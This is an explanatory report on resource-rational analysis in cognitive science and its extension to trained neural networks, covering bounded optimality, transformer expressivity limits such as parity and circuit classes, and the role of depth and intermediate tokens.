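# Explaining trained neural networks as optimal under limited resources

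## What does it mean to be optimal under limits?

Resource-rational analysis is a method for explaining the behaviour of a system that has limited time, memory or computing power. A researcher works out the best the system could do on its task within those limits, then compares this optimum with what the system does. Cognitive scientists developed the method to explain human judgement, especially human errors, since an answer that is far from ideal may still be the best a brain can produce in a second. Researchers now apply it to artificial neural networks, whose designers fix in advance how many steps of computation a network performs and how much information it can hold at each step.

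### Explaining behaviour from the problem

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr proposed that researchers describe any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that run those procedures. The entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone choosing a breakfast cereal. At the computational level, she weighs costs and benefits to find the best option. At the algorithmic level, she might estimate the value of every box and compare them all, pick the box that is best under the most likely outcome, or imagine a few breakfasts and average their values. Neurons or silicon could run any of these procedures. A researcher can therefore identify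 the function correctly and still not know the algorithm.

The psychologist John R. Anderson turned Marr's top level into a working method around 1990. Rational analysis, as he called it, explains behaviour as the optimal solution to the problem that the environment poses, with minimal assumptions about mechanism. Its predictions, Anderson wrote in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, come from the statistics of the environment and don't depend on a theory of how the mind is built. The entry on rational analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science sets out six steps, and the model of human memory that Anderson built with Milson in 1989 shows what each one involves:

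1. Specify the goal of the system. Memory should bring back the facts that a person needs, at little cost in searching.
2. Model the environment to which the system has adapted. How often, how recently and in what pattern a person needed a fact in the past gives the probability that they need it now.
3. Assume as little as possible about computational limits. The memory model assumes only that memories become available one after another.
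4. Derive the optimal behaviour from the first three steps. Memory should offer facts in order of their probability of being useful, and the search should stop once the expected benefit of going on no longer covers its cost.
5. Compare the result with experiments. The model reproduced the effects of frequency, recency and spacing of practice on how accurately and how fast people recall things.
6. If the predictions are off, revise and start again.

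Critics including Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist, attacked step 2. Theorists rarely have hard evidence about the environment that shaped the mind, so they can invent whichever environment makes the observed behaviour optimal, and the explanation becomes a just-so story. Research on memory partly answers this objection. Anderson and Schooler (1991) counted words in *New York Times* headlines and treated each appearance of a word as a demand on the reader's memory. The pattern of demands resembled the one the model had assumed. It led to predictions that matched human memory qualitatively, though the databases of the time were too small for quantitative predictions. When Anderson and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023 with large collections of Twitter messages and Reddit comments, they had to change the model, and the changed version made precise predictions. As in these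 studies, assumptions about the environment ought to come from evidence other than the behaviour being explained.

Step 3 had a different problem. From the late 1960s, psychologists found growing evidence that people systematically break the rules of logic, probability theory and expected utility theory. People rate a conjunction of two events as more likely than one of the events alone. They ignore base rates. Their numerical estimates stay close to whatever number they had in mind beforehand, a bias known as anchoring. Rational analysts could explain some of these findings by arguing that the laboratory task differed from the environment people's strategies had adapted to; Hahn and Warren (2009) gave such an account of the gambler's fallacy. But a method that assumes almost no limits on computation cannot explain biases caused by those limits.

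Exact probabilistic reasoning, the usual standard of optimality in this field, requires a person to weigh every hypothesis. But the number of hypotheses grows so quickly with the size of the problem that people soon cannot consider them all. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that six variables allow more than three million causal structures, and that ten objects can be sorted into groups in more than 100,000 ways.

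Decades earlier, in 1955, Simon had called for a theory of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* opens its discussion with this passage. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. The phrase "bounded rationality" then spread widely and lost precision. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, complain that many who use it never specify which limits they mean or how those limits constrain performance, which leaves infinitely many mechanisms consistent with their claims.

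### The best program that a machine can run

Computer scientists supplied the missing precision. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, began from the observation that perfect rationality, choosing the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, takes computation, and computation takes time. In any environment of interest, no real machine can do it. They then separated two things that earlier definitions had run together. An agent function is a mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. A program is something that a particular machine can run, and running it produces some agent function or other. With V for expected utility in a set of environments **E**, their two definitions come out as:

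perfectly rational: f_opt = the agent function f, out of all agent functions, with the highest V(f, **E**)

bounded-optimal: l_opt = the program l, out of all programs that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, **E**)

A program is boundedly optimal if it does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run. Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with tournament chess on a personal computer. It is easy to write a program that searches the game tree to the end and finds the best move in every position, but on a real machine that program loses on time because it ignores the clock. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, most of which don't even play legal chess. Because that number is finite, at least one of them has the best expected score under tournament rules. The standard is therefore attainable by definition,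 although in general nobody knows which program attains it, and Russell and Subramanian don't identify one for chess.

Their definition also avoids a regress. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should account for the resources that deliberation uses when it maximises utility. But if the agent does this afresh for each decision, it has to work out which deliberations are worthwhile, and that problem is often harder than the original decision. Russell and Subramanian instead had the designer look for the best program beforehand, so the agent only has to run it.

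They proved results for simple machines, with an automated mail sorter as the running example. The sorter has several procedures for reading an address, each with a run time and an average quality. If the next letter arrives at a known time and jams the machine if the previous one is still there, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes before the deadline. If there is no deadline but every second carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its run time.

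These two theorems involve different kinds of limit, and the difference also matters for neural networks. The deadline is a hard limit, which excludes some procedures outright. The price per second is a soft cost, which makes slow procedures less favoured without excluding any. Both can lead to the same choice. Suppose the sorter has procedures worth 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which take 1, 4 and 10 seconds. With a deadline of 5 seconds, the middle procedure wins. With no deadline and a price of 0.05 a second, the net values are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.30, so the middle procedure wins again. An observer can't tell from the choice alone which kind of limit applies. Now make the mail ten times as valuable, so that the procedures are worth 5, 7 and 8. Under the deadline, the middle procedure still wins, because the slowest one still doesn't finish. Under the price, the net values become 4.95, 6.80 and 7.50,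 so the slowest procedure wins. To tell a hard limit from a soft cost, an experimenter has to change the stakes (or the price) and see whether the choice changes.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths carried bounded optimality over to people. In their most general formula the thing to optimise is an entire mind over an entire lifetime, which nobody can compute. So they cut life into episodes and asked for the best heuristic, meaning the best strategy for making one judgement or decision:

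h_best = the h in H_B with the highest value of E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

H_B is the set of strategies that the brain B can execute. The first term is the expected utility of the judgement, decision or change of belief that results from using strategy h. The second is the expected cost of running h, which depends on the time t it takes, the mental resources ρ it uses or blocks during that time, and λ, the value per unit of time of what those resources could have done elsewhere. Both expectations are taken over the situations that the environment produces, given what the person has observed and believed at the start. The equation includes both kinds of limit, since H_B excludes strategies that the brain cannot execute, perhaps because they need an operation that brains lack, and the cost term can rule out a strategy in H_B that is too slow to be worth using.

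In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, development and learning have already solved this equation, at least roughly, so people don't have to solve it in their heads. They already have the solution, often a simple rule of thumb. Lieder and Griffiths expect it to be imperfect, because both experience and the processes of adaptation are limited. When researchers used the equation to derive optimal strategies for planning, people reached about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and agreed with the optimal strategy about 55% of the time.

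The method that goes with the equation has five steps. The analyst (1) describes some aspect of cognition as a problem with a correct solution, as in rational analysis, and (2) posits a class of algorithms the mind might use to approximate that solution, along with the cost of running them and the value of accuracy. She then (3) finds the algorithm in the class that best trades off cost against accuracy and (4) tests its predictions against data. If the predictions fail, she (5) revises the problem or the assumed limits and repeats the process, or stops if the assumptions are already realistic enough. Step 2 is new compared with Anderson. It adds facts from Marr's algorithmic level to the optimisation problem, so step 3 produces a procedure as well as a pattern of behaviour. The danger in step 5 is that an analyst could keep revising the limits after every failure, which raises a serious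 question about whether such accounts can be refuted at all.

Anchoring is the best example of these steps. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* models a person's estimate as a series of small adjustments from a number already in mind. With enough adjustments, the estimate would match the result of exact probabilistic inference, whatever the starting number. But each adjustment takes time, and the number of adjustments that minimises the combined penalty for error and time is often too small to remove the bias towards the starting number. The model predicts that this bias should grow when the penalty for time increases and shrink when the penalty for error increases. Two behavioural experiments confirmed this. Their results are better evidence for the model than a fit to the original bias would have been, because they show how the bias changes when an experimenter changes a penalty.

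*Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023), a philosophical treatment of the subject, describes such accounts as conditional: if this is what it means for things to go well, and these are the agent's limits, then this is the best the agent can do. The utilities that define going well need not belong to the agent in any psychological sense. A theorist may stipulate them, as an experimenter does when she scores answers for accuracy.

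### How many samples should a chooser draw?

Vul and colleagues worked through a puzzle about human judgement in a case small enough to check by hand. When psychologists average over many people, judgements often match the predictions of exact probabilistic inference very closely, but individual answers do not. In a categorisation experiment with more than a hundred participants, the share who put a new item in category A was almost exactly what a Bayesian model predicted. Yet each participant's answers to seven test items seemed to follow only one or a few possible rules, with better-supported rules appearing more often across participants. It is as if each person had drawn one or two samples from the ideal distribution of beliefs and acted on those.

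Suppose, then, that a chooser faces two options, and that everything she knows makes one of them right with probability p. She can't read p off directly. What she can do is imagine how things might stand, drawing one possible state of the world at a time in proportion to its probability, and note which option would be right in it. She draws k such samples and goes with the majority. The chance q that the majority favours the likelier option follows from the binomial distribution. Her answer is right if the majority favours the likelier option and that option is right, or if the majority favours the other option and the other is right, so her accuracy is

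qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

If p = 0.7, one sample gives q = 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Three samples raise q to 0.784 and accuracy to 0.614, and seven raise accuracy to 0.650. However many samples she draws, her accuracy can't exceed 0.7, the accuracy of an ideal chooser who always takes the likelier option.

Samples take time, and so does acting on the decision. If one sample takes one unit of time and acting takes 10 or 100 units, the number of correct choices she makes in 10,000 units is her accuracy times 10,000, divided by the time that one whole decision takes:

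| Samples per decision | Accuracy | Correct choices, acting takes 10 | Correct choices, acting takes 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (guess) | 0.500 | 500 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0.580 | **527** | 57.4 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 472 | 59.6 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 423 | 60.5 |
| 7 | 0.650 | 382 | **60.7** |
| 9 | 0.660 | 348 | 60.6 |

Even numbers of samples can tie, and if ties are broken at random, an even number never does better than the odd number just below it. When acting takes as long as drawing ten samples, one sample is best. The chooser then picks the likelier option 70% of the time and the other 30% of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. By the standard of the ideal chooser this is a mistake, since always taking the likelier option would be right more often, but no other way of using her sampling procedure does better per unit of time. When acting takes as long as drawing a hundred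 samples, seven samples are best.

In the second column, five, seven and nine samples also give results within half a per cent of one another. A person who drew five would therefore lose almost nothing, and finding that people draw five would barely count against the theory. Optimality predicts behaviour precisely only when departing from the optimum causes a large loss.

Vul and colleagues averaged over all values of p from 0.5 to 1, because the chooser doesn't know p, and the conclusion held up. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, a single sample is best for every ratio of action time to sample time below 10. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the ratio has to reach 2 before even one sample is worth drawing. The best number of samples hardly changed when they tried procedures that stop once the evidence favors one answer strongly enough, so the result doesn't depend on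 one arbitrary choice of algorithm.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued in 2008 that a mind which uses two samples is a different kind of thing from a mind that computes the full distribution, not an approximate version of it. Statisticians who approximate a distribution by sampling would want hundreds or thousands of draws, so the objection has force as a claim about beliefs. It is weaker as a claim about decisions, because the first sample brings most of the gain in accuracy that any number of samples can bring. The account depends on the ratio of action time to sample time. If a theorist infers that ratio from the choices themselves, nearly any amount of sampling will be optimal for some ratio. The theorist therefore needs other evidence for the ratio, or at least an experiment showing that the amount of sampling changes when the action time does.

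### From minds to trained networks

A neural network fits this scheme with few changes. The environment becomes the training distribution, the probability distribution that generates the network's training examples. Utility becomes negative loss. The loss measures how bad a prediction was, and for a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the word that came next. Icard likewise describes a loss function as in essence the inverse of a utility function. The machine becomes the architecture. Russell and Subramanian already gave the largest neural network that fits in the machine as one example of a limit on run time.

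Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and updates all the lists in a series of layers before it produces a prediction. The number of layers is the network's depth, and the length of each list is its width. Inside a layer, an operation called attention updates the list at each position with a weighted average of information from other positions. The network computes these averaging weights from the lists themselves. They are different from the network's weights, which are the adjustable parameters that determine what every layer computes. Training changes these parameters little by little to reduce the loss.

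An architecture class is the set of all functions that a network of given design, depth, width and numerical precision can compute under some setting of its weights. It corresponds to the set of programs that Russell and Subramanian's machine can run, or to H_B. Two reference points follow. The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the data distribution, with no limit on computation. Its loss is rarely zero, because the data are usually uncertain, but nothing can do better. The constrained optimum is the function in the architecture class with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution. Writing L for expected loss, a trained network's excess over the ideal splits into two parts:

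L(trained) − L(Bayes) = [L(constrained) − L(Bayes)] + [L(trained) − L(constrained)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from the architecture and can't be removed by training. The second is the optimisation error, which a better setting of the same weights would remove. Statisticians often treat the error from training on a finite sample of the distribution as a separate term, but here it is part of the optimisation error.

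For example, suppose each symbol in a stream of zeros and ones matches the symbol two places back with probability 0.9. A predictor given the last two symbols can achieve the lowest possible loss, 0.469 bits per symbol. If the predictor is given only the last symbol, the best it can do is assign probability 0.5 to each outcome, for a loss of 1 bit, because the odd and even places form two separate streams and the last symbol carries no information about the next. The extra 0.531 bits is approximation error. Now suppose training leaves a network with this one-symbol window assigning probability 0.6 to "one" whatever came before. Its loss is 1.029 bits, and the additional 0.029 bits is optimisation error. Nearly all of the network's excess loss therefore comes from its window, and its loss is within 3% of the best that its design allows. Comparing it only with the Bayes-optimal predictor would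 miss this and make the network seem to ignore an obvious pattern.

When the method is applied to people, the machine is a conjecture, and most of the guessing happens in step 2. For a network, the engineers know the design exactly, and they also know the environment exactly when they generate the training data themselves. A standard transformer performs the same amount of computation for an input of a given length whether the question is easy or hard, so the cost term is the same for every function in the class and doesn't affect which one is best. The only resource constraint left in Lieder and Griffiths's equation is then the hard limit. Models that write out intermediate steps before they answer are an exception.

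Training can reintroduce soft costs. Engineers often add a penalty on the size of the weights, and even without one the training procedure may reach some functions more readily than others. A network that settles on a simpler function with slightly higher loss will have a positive optimisation error by the definition above, even if it has found the exact minimum of loss plus penalty. So whether a gap between a network and its constrained optimum counts as a failure of training depends on what the training was minimising. Whether gradient training reaches the constrained optimum is a separate empirical question.

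Whether a network counts as optimal depends just as much on the choice of architecture class. If the network in the example had a window of two symbols and still predicted 0.5 every time, it would behave exactly like the best one-symbol predictor, but its approximation error would be zero and the whole 0.531 bits would be optimisation error. Because the outputs are the same in both cases, they can't show whether the network is optimal under its limits. Showing that requires establishing what the architecture can compute and then deriving the best function within it.

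## Which limits does a transformer have, and what do they rule out?

The functions in a transformer's architecture class depend on how information moves between positions. Each layer has one or more attention heads, and each head scores the positions it can access and uses those scores to compute a weighted average of information from them. A feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so a six-layer network has six rounds of exchange, however long the input is.

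Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what transformers can compute and treat the parts of the design as resources, in the way that complexity theorists treat time and memory. The main ones are these:

| Resource | What it limits | Hard limit? | Visible in the design? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | Rounds of exchange between positions | Yes | Yes |
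| Width | Numbers that each position carries from layer to layer | Yes | Yes |
| Heads | Separate averages that each position takes per layer | Yes | Yes |
| Precision | Bits in each number | Yes | Yes |
| Context length | Tokens that the network can take in at once | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate output tokens | Extra passes through the network before it answers | Only if someone sets a cap | No |

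The number of bits a transformer can store at one position is at most its width times its numerical precision, so 512 numbers of 16 bits each hold at most 8,192 bits. If the vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, each token takes 16 bits, and an input of 2,048 tokens can carry 32,768 bits, four times what one position can hold. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that because no position can store the whole input, the network has to spread the work over many positions in parallel. Some early proofs that transformers can compute anything avoided this limit by assuming numbers with infinitely many digits.

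Kolaitis and Sengupta keep the network fixed and let the input grow without limit, and they don't count context length as a parameter of the network. Real context windows are limited, for instance to 256,000 tokens, but most of the theorems below also assume a fixed network and unlimited input length.

Intermediate output tokens, often called chain of thought, are the words a model writes before its answer. The person running the model can cap their number. Below the cap, how many the model writes depends on its training, and each one takes time, so the cost term in Lieder and Griffiths's equation applies again.

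### Parity and nested brackets

Parity is the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A machine with one bit of memory can answer it by flipping the bit whenever it reads a one. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves that a transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads cannot answer it. In hard attention, each head puts all its weight on the position with the highest score.

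The proof constructs inputs on which the network must fail. Hahn showed that, in a long enough input, one can fix the values of, say, 10% of the symbols so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining free symbols, where c stays the same however long the input gets. A few of the fixed symbols are chosen to get the highest attention scores from many heads in the first layer, so those heads attend to almost nothing else. Each position after the first layer then depends on only a few symbols, and a simple function of those symbols can replace the whole layer. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on at most c free symbols. Flipping any other free symbol changes the correct answer but not the output, so the network is wrong on one of the two inputs.

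Hahn assumed nothing about the activation functions or the size of the weights, and didn't require the internal states to be lists of numbers, so extra width or precision doesn't help. The same argument covers nested brackets, where the network has to judge whether every bracket in a string closes properly. If the first fifth of the string is all opening brackets and the last fifth is all closing ones, the middle can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the output depends on only a few symbols in the middle.

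The argument applies only to tasks in which no small set of symbols can determine the answer. It does not rule out checking that a string has only ones, which a hard-attention head can do by looking for a zero. Transformers can also recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, because one misplaced letter is enough to reject a string.

Trained transformers use soft attention, which spreads the attention weights over many positions, and Hahn's result for soft attention is weaker. If the network's parameters stay fixed, changing one symbol of an input of length n changes the final internal state by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Hahn then considered a network that predicts the next symbol in strings that can end only after an even number of ones. If the output varies smoothly with the internal state, then as the strings get longer, the expected loss approaches that of a predictor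 that uses only the frequency of each symbol. For nested brackets of two types, round and square, the loss stays above the best possible loss by some constant. These results are especially useful for this report because they put a lower bound on the approximation error itself.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, built a transformer that computes parity exactly with one layer of soft attention. Attention sums the ones in parallel, and the feed-forward network works out whether the sum is odd. This is consistent with the limit on parity because their feed-forward network grows with the length of the input. In a string of 40 symbols, flipping one symbol changes the attention average by 0.025, which a feed-forward network can easily detect. In a string of a million symbols the change is only 0.000001, too small for a network with the same weights to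 detect. So whether parity lies in the architecture class depends on the size of the network relative to the longest input it has to handle.

### What precision rules out

To rule out problems more generally, theorists compare transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates for inputs of one length, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. The two most important classes of problems are AC0 and TC0. AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, where AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. TC0 also allows majority gates, which turn on when more than half of their inputs are on. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0 because its circuits can't compute the majority of n bits.

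Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers belong in TC0 if, for an input of n tokens, every number has a precision of at most a constant times log n bits (with log in base 2) and the feed-forward networks need only a similarly small amount of memory to compute. The assumption about precision is reasonable because log n bits are enough to name any position in the input, which takes 11 bits for 2,048 tokens and 18 bits for 256,000. The result holds because attention takes averages, and circuits with majority gates can average n such numbers at constant depth. The number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so stacking the circuits for all the layers still gives constant depth.

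If TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, a network in TC0 can't exactly solve arbitrary systems of linear equations or decide whether an arbitrary grammar generates an arbitrary string. If TC0 is smaller than NP, the network can't decide whether an arbitrary logical formula has a solution. Nearly all complexity theorists believe both conditions hold, but nobody has proved either. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain why stronger proofs are hard to get. Proving limits on transformers in which every position sees every other would also prove limits on a type of circuit that existing techniques haven't been able to handle, so it would be a breakthrough.

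With a fixed number of bits per number, a transformer can compute only functions in AC0. For example, if the smallest attention weight it can represent is 1/1,024, it can't spread its attention evenly over 5,000 positions, so it can't count them. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) studied constant-depth transformers whose input includes a polynomial number of blank filler tokens. It showed that, above a modest minimum size, these networks compute AC0 if precision is constant and TC0 if it grows. Making them wider, up to a polynomial in the input length, doesn't expand what they can compute.

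These classes are too coarse to separate a network with two layers from one with a hundred, since both have constant depth and so fall into TC0. Later work makes finer distinctions. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), Yang and colleagues (2025) matched transformers layer by layer with a small programming language and obtained a strict hierarchy, in which deeper networks can compute things that shallower ones cannot. Li and Cotterell (2025) matched networks of fixed precision with formulas in a temporal logic, which expresses statements about what comes before or after. But the formula can be exponentially larger than the network, so this match is of little practical help to a researcher who wants to know what one particular network can do.

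### Composing sixty-four shuffles

Tracking cards through a sequence of shuffles shows what a transformer uses depth for. The task is to give the final order of a few cards in a row after T shuffles, each of which rearranges them in a fixed way. The obvious method applies the shuffles one at a time and takes T steps. A transformer that applied one shuffle per layer would need T layers.

Shuffles can also be combined before they are applied to the cards. A shuffle of three cards can be written as a list of where the card in each place goes, so [2,1,3] swaps the first two cards and [1,3,2] swaps the last two. Doing these swaps in order sends the first card to place 2 and then to place 3, the second card to place 1, and the third to place 2, so the pair acts as the single shuffle [3,1,2]. If the next two shuffles are [2,3,1] and [2,1,3], they combine into [1,3,2]. Combining the two results gives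 [2,1,3], the same answer as applying all four shuffles in order. Applying them in order takes four steps, but merging takes two rounds because the two merges in the first round can happen at the same time.

Liu and colleagues proved that this works for any machine with a finite number of states, where each input symbol moves the machine from one state to another. For T inputs, a transformer needs log₂ T layers, rounded up. After the first layer, each position holds the combined effect of the last two inputs. In the second layer, each position combines its own entry with the one two places back, so it covers the last four inputs. For T = 64, the remaining layers look 4, 8, 16 and 32 places back, which makes six layers in total and gives the right state after every input. Two heads per layer are enough. To follow a card through five places, the construction uses 12 numbers at each position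 and at most 30 units in each hidden layer of the feed-forward networks.

Fewer than six layers can still be enough if each layer merges more than two shuffles. The feed-forward network then has to handle more combinations. Five cards have 120 orderings, and a network that simply stored the result of every combination would need a table of the following size:

| Layers | Shuffles merged at once | Entries in the table |
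| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 | 14,400 |
| 3 | 4 | about 207 million |
| 2 | 8 | about 4 × 10^16 |
| 1 | 64 | about 10^133 |

These counts are for the crudest possible method. Liu and colleagues' 30 units replace the 14,400 entries in the first row, and a clever design would presumably reduce the other counts too. But a network that can't exploit any structure in the task needs much more width to make up for less depth.

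A transformer can sometimes track T shuffles with a depth that doesn't grow with T. If every shuffle moves some cards from the front of a row of five to the back, the order of the shuffles doesn't matter, and a single layer can add up the numbers of cards moved and take the remainder after dividing by five. Liu and colleagues proved that a much larger family of machines, called solvable, also has shortcuts whose depth doesn't grow with T. The family includes all shuffles of four cards, although the widths in their general construction grow exponentially with the number of states. It doesn't include arbitrary shuffles of five cards. For those, no network of constant depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision works for all T, unless TC0 equals NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates solve in logarithmic depth. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but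 nobody has proved it.

A three-layer network that merges only in pairs gives the right order after each of the first eight shuffles. After the ninth, it is missing one shuffle. If each shuffle is equally likely to be any of the 120, the missing one makes every final order equally likely, so the network can do no better than guess, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 1 in 120.

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such machines, using sequences of 100 random inputs. On every machine, the best network got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences, and there are far too many possible sequences for the networks to have memorised them. Machines with more complicated structure needed more layers, and shuffles of five cards needed the most. These are the best results of 20 training runs per setting. Training was unstable, and accuracy in some runs fell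 as training went on. Liu and colleagues did not claim that the networks had found the constructions in their proofs, although some attention patterns agreed with one of those constructions.

The shortcuts were brittle. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to compute parity on strings of 40 symbols, with ones and zeros equally likely. Accuracy fell sharply on strings with many more or many fewer ones, and it also fell on longer strings. A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, remained perfectly accurate. They think the transformers count the ones and then look up whether the count is odd, so they fail on counts they have rarely seen. The experiments support this explanation, since accuracy got worse as the count moved away from what was typical in training.

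A transformer can fail this way and still get a perfect score on the training distribution. Strings with 38 ones out of 40 almost never occur when both symbols are equally likely, so getting them wrong has almost no effect on the expected loss. Two functions that differ only on such strings are both almost optimal, so optimality under limits can't predict which of them a trained network will compute.

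### Following a chain of links

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a task that requires following a chain of k links, which can lie anywhere in the input. The input is a string such as "baebcabebdea". To follow one link, you take the last letter, a, find its previous occurrence, and return the letter after it, which is b. To follow a second link, you do the same from that b. The previous b is followed by c, so the answer is c. Following k links seems to require k steps, because each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

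But all positions can find their own links at the same time. Each position can then look up the link stored at the place its own link points to, which covers two links. The next layer covers four, and the next eight. Sanford and colleagues proved that this takes log k layers, rounded down, plus two, and that one head and a constant width are enough for any k.

Sanford and colleagues also gave evidence that much shallower networks can't do it. They showed that a large set of computers exchanging messages can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers, provided that width times heads is small compared with the length of the input. Computer scientists conjecture that such computers need about log N rounds to tell whether N points form one ring or two rings of half the size. If they are right, a transformer whose width times heads stays sufficiently below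 k needs a depth of at least some constant times log k. The restriction on width is essential, because a position with room for the whole input could collect all of it in one layer, and the feed-forward network, which they allow to compute any function, could then compute the answer.

Their experiment is the clearest case of a limit showing up in trained networks. They trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters and up to 16 links. Four layers handled up to 4 links, five layers up to 8, and six layers all 16, matching the formula. The attention patterns also matched intermediate steps of the construction. The lower bound holds only for long inputs and leaves out the constants, so in principle a network this size could have handled 16 links in five layers. None did, and widening the networks didn't change the relationship between layers and links. That suggests the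 construction is close to the best that networks of this kind can do, or at least the best that training finds.

### What intermediate tokens add

These limits apply to a single pass through the network. When a model writes a token, the token joins the input for the next pass, so the network can use its own earlier results. In the card example, a shallow network can write the order after the first shuffle, then read it back along with the second shuffle, and so on. It needs about 64 tokens for 64 shuffles, and no pass has to do more than one step.

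Merrill and Sabharwal had noted in 2022 that a model that reads its own output falls outside their theorem. The results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect show how much this changes, depending on how many tokens the model may write for an input of length n:

| Intermediate tokens | What the network can compute, with precision of order log n |
| --- | --- |
| About log n | Nothing beyond TC0 |
| In proportion to n | Only problems solvable in time proportional to n² |
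| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (P) |
| No limit | Whatever a computer with unlimited memory can compute |

The results for tokens in proportion to n and for polynomially many tokens apply to an idealised attention that averages equally over the highest-scoring positions. For the softmax attention of real transformers, Jiang and colleagues proved in 2026 that a transformer with unlimited tokens and logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. With a constant number of bits per number, the network stays in AC0 even with about log n tokens.

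In the proofs of the larger gains, the transformer imitates a Turing machine. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the network adds up the moves to get the head's location on the tape, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote. The sequence of tokens replaces the tape, which no single token position could store.

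However, intermediate tokens are a slow substitute for depth. Sanford and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer needs at least k intermediate tokens to follow a chain of k links, unless it is very wide. Each added token lets the one-layer network follow at most one more link, while each layer added to a deeper network doubles the number of links it can follow in a single pass.

Networks don't always use the tokens, even when they can. Liu and colleagues gave their networks a scratchpad, in which the running state appears after each input, but the networks could still ignore it and learn the same brittle shortcut. They learned the step-by-step method only when attention also favoured nearby positions. That method held up on longer strings and on unusual mixtures of ones and zeros.

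### Why these limits explain so little behaviour

A resource-rational explanation has to predict what a limited system will do, but the theorems mostly show what it can't do, and only for some inputs. A network that can't compute parity gets at least one string wrong at every sufficiently long length. The constrained optimum, however, depends on average loss over the training distribution. A network that fails on one string in a million and a network that fails on half of them both fail to compute parity, yet the approximation error is negligible for the first and very large for the second. Hahn made a similar point early on. Transformers do well on natural language, which linguists usually describe with grammars that allow unlimited nesting, and Hahn suggested that models too weak for those grammars can still approximate language well. Yao and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues discuss,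 later gave a two-layer transformer that handles nested brackets as long as the nesting depth stays below a fixed bound.

The restriction to long inputs matters just as much. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a network can easily solve the excluded problems when the input is short, and "short" may include every input used in practice. For example, under the bound for one-layer networks, a network that writes fewer than k tokens needs width times heads times precision to be at least some constant times N/k^6, where N is the input length. For N = 262,144 and k = 8, N/k^6 is 1. A network with a single head and a width of 512 numbers at 16 bits each has a product of 8,192, so the theorem doesn't rule it out unless the constant is larger than 8,192.

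The set of functions a transformer can compute is also vast, even after these exclusions. Ten bits have 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2^1,024 yes-or-no functions of ten bits, a number with 309 digits. A transformer can gather the ten bits in one position, and a feed-forward network with one unit for each possible input can then compute any of these functions, including the correct one for a given task and the one that gets every input wrong. If such a network makes errors after training, they must come from the training data or the training procedure, not from its depth or width. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) makes the general point that the existence of a solution doesn't guarantee that standard training will find it.

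Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the way a theorist models layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the numbers in each layer, can drastically change what the transformer can compute. They see connecting these theoretical results to real trained models as a central challenge for the field.

I think hard limits can still help explain trained networks. In Sanford and colleagues' experiment, the number of layers was enough to predict which networks would follow 8 links and fail on 16, because the task needed the whole chain, the networks were narrow, and only following the links gave a good answer. But the depth formula doesn't predict what a five-layer network will answer when the chain has 16 links. Predicting that requires finding the constrained optimum for five layers, which is harder than showing that five layers can't compute the correct function. Researchers have solved problems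 of this kind for some very small transformers, including networks with a single layer.

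## What is the best learner that a shallow transformer can be?

In-context learning means adapting to a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. For example, a language model given three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word, can often translate the fourth. Researchers study a much simpler version called in-context linear regression because they can work out what an ideal learner would do and, for some very small networks, the best the network can do within its limits.

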